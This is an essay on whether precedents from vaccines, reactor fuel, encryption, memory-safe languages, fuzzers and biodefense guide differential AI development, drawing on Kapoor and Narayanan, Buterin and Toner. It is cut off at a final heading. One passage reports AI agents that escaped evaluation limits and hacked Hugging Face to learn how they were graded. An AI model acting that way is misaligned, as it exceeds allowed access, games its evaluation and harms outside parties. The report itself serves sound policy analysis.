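# Where biosecurity and security precedents for differential development fail to fit AI

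## What differential development is and the cases it is argued from

Differential technology development is a strategy for managing dangerous technologies by changing the order in which they arrive. Its supporters assume that if people can build something useful, someone eventually will, so they focus on timing, such as developing a vaccine before someone engineers the virus, or a better lock before a better lockpick. The idea grew out of writing on catastrophic risk in the early 2000s. It now appears in debates about artificial intelligence, where it means favoring research that makes AI safer, and AI tools that help defenders, over work that mainly makes AI more powerful.

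Much of the argument for differential development relies on precedent. Governments, foundations or companies have deliberately funded protective technologies in vaccines, reactor fuel, encryption and programming languages, and in most of these cases the technology was developed and did some good. How far these cases can guide AI policy depends on what made them work: who paid, how many years it took, and what kind of opponent the defense had to stop.

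### The principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of differential development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least when it needs no rare materials or large facilities. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

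In the same essay, Bostrom wrote that developments that help attack and defense equally are neutral for security, unless they come from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case the technological lead is itself an advantage. He also included superintelligent AI among the technologies to accelerate, because people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could help with other risks in the meantime. AI has been hard to classify under differential development from the beginning because it is both a hazard and a defense.

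A group based mostly at Oxford later turned the idea into a proposal for science policy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, describe it as looking for chances to affect the relative timing of innovations in order to reduce a specific risk. Their model is climate policy, which favored low-emission energy over fossil fuels. The claim became more modest with each draft. The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* offered a "responsible innovation principle". The revision of December 2023 called it "one lens", and no substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name altogether. All three keep the same two requirements: someone must be able to anticipate what a technology will do, and someone must be able to change when it arrives. (Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder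 of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a wider program on similar ground, which he calls defensive acceleration.)

One technology can reduce the danger of another in three ways. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine protects people without altering the virus. A safety technology modifies the dangerous thing itself. Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of permissive action links, coded locks introduced in the 1960s to reduce the risk of nuclear weapons being misused. A substitute technology does the same job with less risk, as when solar panels replace coal power.

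Defensive technologies are not always separate from the technologies they make safer. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although they are parts of the car. Adding a safeguard also does not ensure that people will use it properly. Military officers resented the coded locks he cites, the services were slow to put them into use, and someone may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Security engineers' maxim for such cases is to build security in rather than bolt it on afterwards.

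### The offense-defense balance

Whether a protective technology is worth hurrying depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and of defending against them. The term comes from the study of land war, where it described how hard it was to seize an opponent's territory. In a standard illustration, if a state must spend $3 million on its forces to beat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3 to 1.

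Garfinkel and Dafoe show that a single ratio leaves out a lot, because an offense-defense balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The same hospital network might be easy for a foreign intelligence service to breach and hard for a teenager, so nobody can check the claim that "cyber favors offense" until it specifies who is attacking whom, how and for what purpose.

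The ratio can also change with the amounts invested. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat an attack's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. For a given D, they find the smallest A that would give the attacker a chosen level of success, then divide D by that A. A higher ratio means an easier attack; in the example above it is one third. Doubling both budgets often changes this ratio. For example, a wall along half a border protects the defender little because the attacker can go around it, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. Their historical parallel is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border. In their models of ground invasion and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender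 later, once the defender begins to cover every gap. They had AI in mind, since it will in effect multiply the number of flaws that either side can find.

People also use "offense-defense balance" for different quantities. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the extent of the damage, the incentive to attack, and the difficulty or inconvenience of acting, and concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful. Whichever side is ahead, the task is to push the balance further toward defense. This suits differential development, which is a claim about which direction to push.

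However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offense, since a tool that detects software vulnerabilities may help an attacker find a way in. The easiest cases for differential development are separable defenses, which people can improve without also improving the means of attack. A measles vaccine comes close to this.

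### When the approach should work

Sandberg draws his conditions from a history of bans. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and members of the US Congress tried to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder. He finds that bans can hold where a technology needs large, costly and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail against things that are cheap, light and widely wanted. Restrictions on nuclear weapons partly succeeded because the materials and key components stayed hard to obtain, even though the general secrets got out. Because "none of the bans have been watertight," Sandberg asks when speeding up protective technologies might work better.

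Differential development requires someone to judge a technology's effects in advance. Sandberg thinks this is possible more often than skeptics suppose, particularly when the risk follows from a defining feature. Physicists could tell from the energies involved that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one, long before anyone had built one. Effects are also easier to judge if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. But even interested experts miss important uses. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

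More money and effort also have to speed up defensive research. The best prospects are neglected fields with a working technical core that researchers can improve, since entirely new tools may take too long or never arrive. Solar power is the encouraging case, because the price of a module has dropped about 20 percent with every doubling of the total shipped. Sandberg is wary of more famous examples such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more, but both came out of superpower rivalry and used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget.

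A defense should act directly on the risk, through a short causal chain, and be simple and cheap enough to be available wherever the danger is. People must also be able to make the defense itself safe. For example, researchers have proposed wildlife vaccines that spread from host to host on their own. These would protect whole populations at low cost, but they would also release an engineered virus into the wild. Sandberg would prefer a delivery method that uses no virus.

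He adds, more hopefully, that a protective invention needs only one funder to see its value, even if most overlook it. The same effect makes harmful inventions more likely, since one reckless or mistaken developer is enough, and the odds of there being one rise with the number of people who could develop the invention.

Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies a poor fit for differential development. They are hard to judge because their effects are unpredictable and their good and bad uses are mixed together. His examples of inventions whose overall value people still dispute include the internet and encryption. He does recommend differential development for AI, but he mainly wants to accelerate research on keeping AI safe, which is a much narrower field than AI itself.

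### Seven cases

**Vaccine platforms** are reusable delivery systems. Developers insert a genetic sequence from a new pathogen and keep the rest of the design, the factory process and much of the safety data. The mRNA platform builds on about six decades of publicly funded research, which *How Did We Get Here* traces back to the discovery of mRNA in 1961. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one US agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), awarded more than $10 billion for vaccine development, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. The first mRNA vaccines reached the public about eleven months after Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus. To make future responses faster, the G7 established the 100 Days Mission in 2021, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, drugs and tests within 100 days of a pandemic threat, according to Devex,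 an international development news outlet.

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo put that ambition to a hard test in 2026. The virus is a rare relative of Ebola, and it had no approved vaccine. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on May 17. *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a brief from CEPI, the coalition that funds much of the world's epidemic vaccine research, reports that the Serum Institute of India made doses for trials two weeks after receiving the materials, and that the first volunteers were injected within 12 or 13 weeks. On day 100, two candidates were in early safety trials and none was approved. CEPI announced that the first vaccine specific to the virus entered an efficacy trial on November 30, which was day 197. By then the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

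The platforms clearly shortened design and manufacture, but they helped less with other parts of the response. Laboratories had survivor samples but struggled to move them across borders, and researchers still had no rapid way to measure an immune response. CEPI described these gaps in a brief that also appealed for money, so it had reason to emphasize them. But the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) had already concluded in January, before the outbreak, that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas".

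**Pathogen-agnostic surveillance** is meant to detect outbreaks without testing for a particular pathogen. An ordinary laboratory test detects one known pathogen, but in this method scientists sequence all the genetic material in a sample and then work out what was there. In 2007, researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control used an early form of it on blood from an unexplained outbreak in Uganda's Bundibugyo district and discovered the virus behind the 2026 emergency. In January 2020, a Shanghai laboratory had the genome of the new coronavirus about 40 hours after receiving a sample. In both cases, the samples came from patients who were already ill. Projects such as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which started at MIT in 2021 and runs largely on philanthropic money, sequence wastewater in the hope of detecting outbreaks earlier.

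Outbreak detection in general has become faster. CEPI retrospectively estimates that the delay between the first case and a report to the World Health Organization was three months for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, one month for COVID-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from sequencing, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat still lists limited early detection among the persistent failings that the 2025 outbreaks exposed.

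**Market pull incentives** address the risk that a company develops a vaccine for an outbreak that never happens and is left without a buyer. A government or fund promises in advance to buy the vaccine. In an early large example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. In 2020 the US program Operation Warp Speed ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* explains that firms normally wait for good early results before paying for the large final trials, but ran phases in parallel when public money covered the risk. The program started in May and the first authorization came in December. Moderna received research funding as well as a guaranteed market, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of pull incentives alone. Pfizer is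 better evidence because its US contract was an order for 100 million doses, with $1.95 billion payable if the vaccine succeeded.

The pooled purchasing scheme COVAX delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries and saved an estimated 2.7 million lives, according to CEPI's *Our impact*, though CEPI co-founded the scheme. Advance orders also determined which countries had to wait for vaccines. By February 2021 Israel had given 78 doses per 100 people, while *How Did We Get Here* puts Pakistan and Cambodia below 0.1. Morten (2023), in *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine*, partly blames weak contracts, under which the US government took on much of Moderna's risk without securing the affordable access that the public expected in return.

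**Converting research reactors** is a case of substitution. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors worldwide, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium, the material that a thief or a government would need for a simple bomb. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began paying for work on fuel enriched to less than 20 percent, which is impractical for a weapon. Less enriched fuel must hold more uranium in the same space to keep the reactor useful. In 1988 US regulators approved a dense fuel that suited many reactors, but reactors that were harder to convert needed an even denser one. The program has since converted or confirmed the closure of more than 100 reactors and isotope plants. In 2016, however, the US National Academies counted 74 civilian reactors that still used highly enriched fuel or planned to.

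**Public cryptography** protects messages, payments and software updates from eavesdroppers and forgers. Until the 1970s, the serious expertise was mostly inside intelligence agencies. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. A team at MIT produced a practical version the next year. Government research grants supported much of the early academic work, and companies and nonprofits later paid to deploy encryption. The US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Sandberg says those controls failed because code was easy to move and trade over the internet was growing. Deployment still took decades. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free encryption certificates, reported that the share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection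 rose from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020.

Sandberg's "clear example" of differential development is post-quantum cryptography, a newer branch of the field that designs encryption to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption in use when he wrote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024, before anyone had demonstrated a quantum computer that could break the existing encryption.

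**Memory-safe languages** prevent a family of software flaws. In C and C++, which underlie most operating systems, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or write the wrong part of the computer's memory, and attackers can use this to break in. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were of this type. Older safe languages such as Java prevented these errors but gave up some speed and control. Rust avoids most of that tradeoff by checking the code before it runs. The programmer Graydon Hoare began it as a side project in 2006, and the browser maker Mozilla later funded it. Its first stable version came out in 2015, and a foundation funded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others has supported it since 2021. As Google's Android team wrote more of its new code in safe languages, leaving most of its old code alone, memory errors fell from 76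 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Memory-safe languages are a threat-agnostic defense, meaning that they work without anyone knowing who will attack or how.

**The growth of US biodefense after 2001** is the cautionary case. That autumn, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and sickening 17. Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to several billion a year within a few years. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and similar agents. The money did produce defenses. BARDA, created in 2006, has backed products that proved useful in outbreaks of Ebola and monkeypox, and its investments supported more than 130 COVID-19 partnerships, according to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*.

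The same spending gave more laboratories and more people access to dangerous organisms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2009 that no single agency was responsible for tracking the number of high-containment laboratories in the country. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had for years been shipping anthrax samples that it believed were dead, for use in defensive research and testing. Some of the spores were alive, and by that July the department had counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's biodefense institute, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If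 the FBI was right, the attack that prompted the expansion came from inside the defensive program.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the defense could be developed largely without helping attackers. Low-enriched fuel gives a bomb-maker no new capability, learning Rust does not make a programmer better at breaking into programs written in C, and a purchase guarantee for vaccines does not give anyone a weapon. Encryption is a partial exception, because it hides criminals as well as their victims, and ransomware gangs use public-key methods to lock other people's files. Biodefense is the full exception, because testing a vaccine or a detector against anthrax requires anthrax and people who know how to handle it.

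Defenders also had years to act, usually decades. The quick results of 2020 drew on research that went back to 1961. Where there was less earlier research, as with Bundibugyo, the epidemic spread before a vaccine was ready. Even with years to act, defenders could still be late. Attackers were exploiting memory errors in the 1980s, long before Rust existed, and the attacks caused losses in the meantime. Of the seven cases, only the new quantum-resistant encryption clearly had its standards ready before the threat, and software makers still had to install it.

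The work was spread across universities, standards bodies, health agencies, reactor operators and rival companies. None of the cases closely resembles restricted early access, in which an AI developer gives a model to chosen defenders before general release. But the work was more concentrated than the long lists of partners suggest. The United States paid for much of the reactor program, and Rust's early growth depended on one company. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says progress on pandemic countermeasures depends heavily on a few funders, several of which cut their budgets in 2025.

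Finally, the adversary in these cases was a person, a state or a pathogen. Thieves and intelligence services adapt to new defenses and viruses evolve, but all of them were separate from the defense, which stayed under its owners' control. Biodefense again fits worst because the danger included the program's own staff and stocks, though a person still had to mail the letters or mislabel the samples.

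## The view that the lessons carry over through resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society can deal with the misuse of AI much as it dealt with the misuse of the internet. In their Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and doubt that it is about to become an uncontrollable superintelligence. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whoever causes it. They mostly reject nonproliferation, which manages a risk by limiting a capability to a few actors.

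The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their economic argument. Thompson was less convinced on safety, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their makers did not foresee, and he thought this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with another Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

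In their reply, they treat misuse separately from jobs. They expect AI to change employment slowly, because companies have to build products around a new model, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators before they gain much from it. An attacker can skip these steps, so slow adoption does not protect against misuse. Their case on misuse depends instead on the offense-defense balance and on how much defenders do to improve it.

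### Why they expect restrictions to erode

Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Sandberg, think the controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the key material, enriched uranium, is hard to get. Converting research reactors relied on the same bottleneck.

Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent material to control for AI. The core techniques are well known, and hostile states can match the best models within months. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that these are only months behind the best closed models. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of catching up. To keep a restriction working, a government would therefore have to keep adding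 to it. It might start by licensing developers, then limit open-weight models, then limit access to capable models over the internet. They ask whether supporters of restriction would also control the movement of researchers between countries, and where those supporters would stop.

Proponents of resilience also consider nonproliferation brittle, because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's parameters, or a breakthrough makes training much cheaper, the protection fails everywhere at once, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defenses. Concentrating the market adds a related danger, because a flaw in one model exposes every product that runs on it, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. Defenses spread across society tend to fail one at a time. A hospital with good email filters and offline backups has some protection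 whichever model the attacker used, even if the hospital across town has neither.

Putting the safeguard inside the model has a further problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. An attacker might use AI to scan social media for personal details, pick out employees of a large company and write each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and a model cannot distinguish an attacker's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. They conclude that the main defenses have to be where the attack arrives, in mail filters, browser warnings, operating systems and staff training.

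They do not oppose every restriction. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the degree that it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for it, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before release much less extraordinary, and they think it could give defenders useful time to prepare. They regard export controls on chips as modest too, though not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

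### The fuzzer precedent

The main precedent for this view comes from software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash often points to a memory error, the kind of flaw that Rust prevents. A symbolic execution engine instead treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It follows the program down each branch and collects the conditions an input must meet to get there. A solver then looks for a specific input that meets them.

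If a program fails only when one 32-bit field holds a particular value, a fuzzer guessing at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the failure on each try, while symbolic execution can solve for the value directly. But symbolic execution is less effective when a program has many possible paths, and just 30 independent yes-or-no branches create more than a billion of them, so engineers often combine the two methods.

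Kapoor and Narayanan call these tools "superhuman" because for years they have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they became core tools of defense, and defenders funded much of their development. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why the further improvement from language models should call for extraordinary measures if society has already adapted to the jump from unaided experts to automated tools. Google has already added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software, and the combination finds potential security problems more effectively than the older methods.

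Proponents of this view give deeper access as the main reason defenders did well. A software company has the source code, so it can build a version of its program that halts at the first memory error and run it on thousands of machines before anyone outside has a copy. An outsider may have only the finished product or, for an online service, no copy at all. Sending millions of malformed requests to a live server attracts attention. The company can also fix a flaw for everyone who installs the patch, while the attacker has to find another.

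The defense against internet worms is their broader example. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their code automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing patches. (They also cite the failed US restrictions on encryption.)

The long record of cyberattacks gives this view some support. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* recalls Leon Panetta's warning, as US Defense Secretary, of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", and notes that the predicted global catastrophes have not happened, although cyberattacks have done plenty of harm. But it is hard to infer from this that defenders had the advantage. Attackers may have had little to gain from a catastrophe, or too few skilled people to cause one. Scholars still dispute which side has historically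 had the advantage, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* finds that they appear to lean toward offense.

### Biological attacks

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about biological weapons. AI may make the information easier to find, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, access specialized equipment and apply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working in a lab and that written instructions convey poorly. Defenders can intervene at each of these steps without controlling AI models.

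One such place is the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen their orders. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening, closer tracking of who has access to dangerous materials, and AI tools that assess the risk of new compounds. They also recommend having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defenses. These measures would work equally well against an attacker who learned from a textbook. In 2025 they went further and wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is widely available online.

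This argument fits the older precedents better than the cyber argument does, because screening DNA orders is itself a way of keeping something dangerous out of most hands. That complicates the case against nonproliferation. Screening restricts materials, as uranium controls do, instead of restricting the model. It also has the weaknesses of any chokepoint, since a buyer whom one supplier turns away can try a less careful one. The argument also assumes that models mainly supply information. If a model can work out why an experiment failed and suggest what to try next, it also supplies part of the practical skill.

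Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that some of their program depends on AI staying "normal". They say most resilience measures would help whatever happens, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Others could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as encouraging open-weight models, making AI widely available to defenders and having several regulators instead of one. They recommend pursuing these riskier measures cautiously, while preparing to change course.

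### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin recommends many of the same defenses but takes a much darker view of AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he described AI as a new type of mind that could overtake humans. He later told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at about 8 or 9 percent. Through his program of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, he aims to speed up technologies that shift the balance from offense toward defense without handing more power to a central authority.

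He divides defense into four domains. In the physical world, the large-scale domain covers infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine connected during the war. The small-scale domain is biology, where he favors air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring and faster vaccines. He splits the digital world by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees when someone breaks into a bank account, and he calls protection against this cyber defense. People often disagree about misinformation, so what he calls info defense needs tools that opposing groups will trust. His favorite example is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum find it helpful.

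*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes how the biological defenses might work together in an imagined 2042. A new virus appears, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Filters in buildings have already greatly reduced transmission. If 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, each case leads on average to fewer than one new case, and the outbreak dies out. Most of these defenses work regardless of the threat, or do so after a software update, and no government has to compel anyone to use them.

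Buterin insists on decentralization for two reasons. He thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbors despite a weak central government. He also thinks the danger often comes from the center. For instance, governments have funded risky virus research, and militaries are willing to do frightening things and can make mistakes. He therefore intends his tools to work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge.

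Buterin has since applied the same principle to AI companies. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) objects to a plan in which the more responsible companies build dangerous AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safer. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep this plan open as an option. Buterin thinks it is functionally the same as openly racing for dominance, though he says he has only medium confidence in any of his claims about where AI is going.

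Buterin made his largest revision in the 2025 essay. Critics concerned with AI safety had told him that his defenses would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. On that schedule, they argued, accelerating good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the bad ones. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and proposed two responses.

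The first is legal liability for harm. Making users liable would push them toward AI that stays under their direction, but many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His more unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophic attack. This would give everyone who runs a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it, which a strategy of resilience needs. It would also put the heaviest burden on organizations with old systems and little money, unless they could get insurance or public help.

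If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that lets them run only if they receive three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt one army or company. He would not restrict consumer hardware.

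Buterin disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about whether AI has a bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They say it has none, while he treats large quantities of specialized chips as something close to one, at least for a while. Much of the disagreement is about how long a bottleneck would last and what it is meant to prevent. A cut in computing power might delay the training of a new superintelligent system, but it would do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a capable open-weight model. Buterin calls both proposals temporary stopgaps because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

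### Whether the fuzzer is a fair precedent

A fuzzer finds inputs that crash a program. An attacker must then determine whether the flaw is usable, write an exploit (code that uses it to break in), get past the target's other protections and decide what to do once inside. Defenders can skip most of this work, since a programmer can often fix a bug without knowing how to exploit it. Free fuzzers may have favored defenders partly because they automated a step that both sides needed and left the attacker's additional steps difficult. A model that also writes working exploits makes those steps easier too.

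Automated exploits date back to at least 2016, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven machines found flaws, wrote exploits and patched their own software without human help. However, they ran on a simplified operating system built for the event. Defenders can also use exploits to tell dangerous flaws from harmless ones, and the model that wrote an exploit may be able to draft the patch. Defenders also keep some of their advantage in access, because a company can let a model inspect its private code and internal network. That advantage is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can read just as easily.

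Kapoor and Narayanan have become less confident about the offense-defense balance. In 2025 they wrote that restricting automated tools for finding flaws would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they find it plausible that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, will upset the balance, and they see enough evidence for urgent action. They also say that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Narayanan had earlier been calmer about how prepared the world was for catastrophic risks, writing "We have work to do but we're on track" in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides on the World Bank's website.

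The September essay followed an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Security practitioners largely blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions and did not see the hack as a new milestone. But the agents did far more than detect flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan now single out cyberoffense as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously, which fuzzers could not do.

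The fuzzer precedent is still good evidence that defenders can benefit from a powerful, freely available tool when they own the software, can test it early and can distribute a fix, but it is weak evidence about a tool that can conduct the whole attack. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will create short-term opportunities for offense and a long-term advantage for defense. If that is right, the precedent may be a reasonable guide to the long-term outcome but not to the years before it.

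### Painful transitions and missing investment

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that those years can be bad. When self-spreading malware was new, they write, the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset". Fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, as one from the Montreal area did to Yahoo, Amazon and eBay in 2000. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

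In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, an experimental program that infected about 10 percent of the machines on the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that the accident helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks, and that people should welcome incidents like the one at Hugging Face for the same reason. This way of learning works as long as the early failures are small. Failures in computer networks mostly have been, but an engineered pandemic might not be.

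The organizations most at risk have gained least from better tools. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls such places "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and staff their security roles poorly. It argues that optimism about AI-aided defense does not match the reality for most companies. Slow adoption, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe, makes this worse. A hospital has to find the money, test a patch on its medical devices and retrain its staff before a new defensive tool helps it, while an attacker, as they point out, can begin at once.

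The gap can last for decades. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They see the same pattern, with higher stakes, as operators build AI into critical infrastructure. A model that fails at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, but a failed control system could leave a city without power or water. They want operators to add safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a normal part of life.

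Resilience needs funding, but the people it protects often will not pay for it. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) observed that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, and that Buterin had not said in his first essay how markets should change. Buterin's later answers were liability and new ways of funding public goods, including one in which human jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgments to thousands more. These approaches are much less proven than the direct government spending behind reactor conversion or the COVID-19 vaccines.

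Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and small businesses, and rewards for finding flaws beyond technology companies' products. They regard Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software, and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants as important but insufficient. The remaining work would require legislatures to fund it, agencies to cooperate and someone to quickly warn thousands of organizations. They concede that the US government is not known for doing this well and that its record on resilience has been "underwhelming". They cite a recent letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks, but note that it is only a letter so far.

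They also think this weakness explains much of the appeal of nonproliferation, since a president can impose restrictions on a few companies without waiting for everyone else. They expect governments that keep neglecting resilience to end up with such restrictions anyway, at a higher cost and with less effect.

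## The view that the lessons hold only until a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that defenders can prepare for a dangerous AI capability before it spreads, but have only until then to do so. This deadline is her main addition to Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. She accepts most of the case for alarm, including that advanced models could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single success might kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of most hands indefinitely.

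### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner notes that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly once someone has built it. A policy can therefore have a frontier target, meaning whichever systems are most advanced at the moment, or a fixed-capability target, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. A government that wants to know how fast AI is approaching human-level ability has a frontier target, and can watch the few companies able to afford to build these systems. A fixed capability is just as dangerous after it becomes cheap, so the number of people a government would have to watch keeps growing.

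To show why nuclear controls are a poor guide to AI misuse, Toner imagines that advances in bomb design steadily reduced how much uranium a small weapon needed and how highly it had to be enriched. At first, inspectors would only have to track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Bomb-making did not develop this way, which is partly why converting research reactors is still worth paying for. With AI, she says, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

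The distinction helps sort the proposed restrictions. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement, but they might limit how many countries or companies can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. Toner doubts that control features built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement about advanced AI. Buterin's emergency cut in computing power also aims at the frontier, so it could work for a while even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that older capabilities will spread regardless.

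### What cheaper computing does for the leaders

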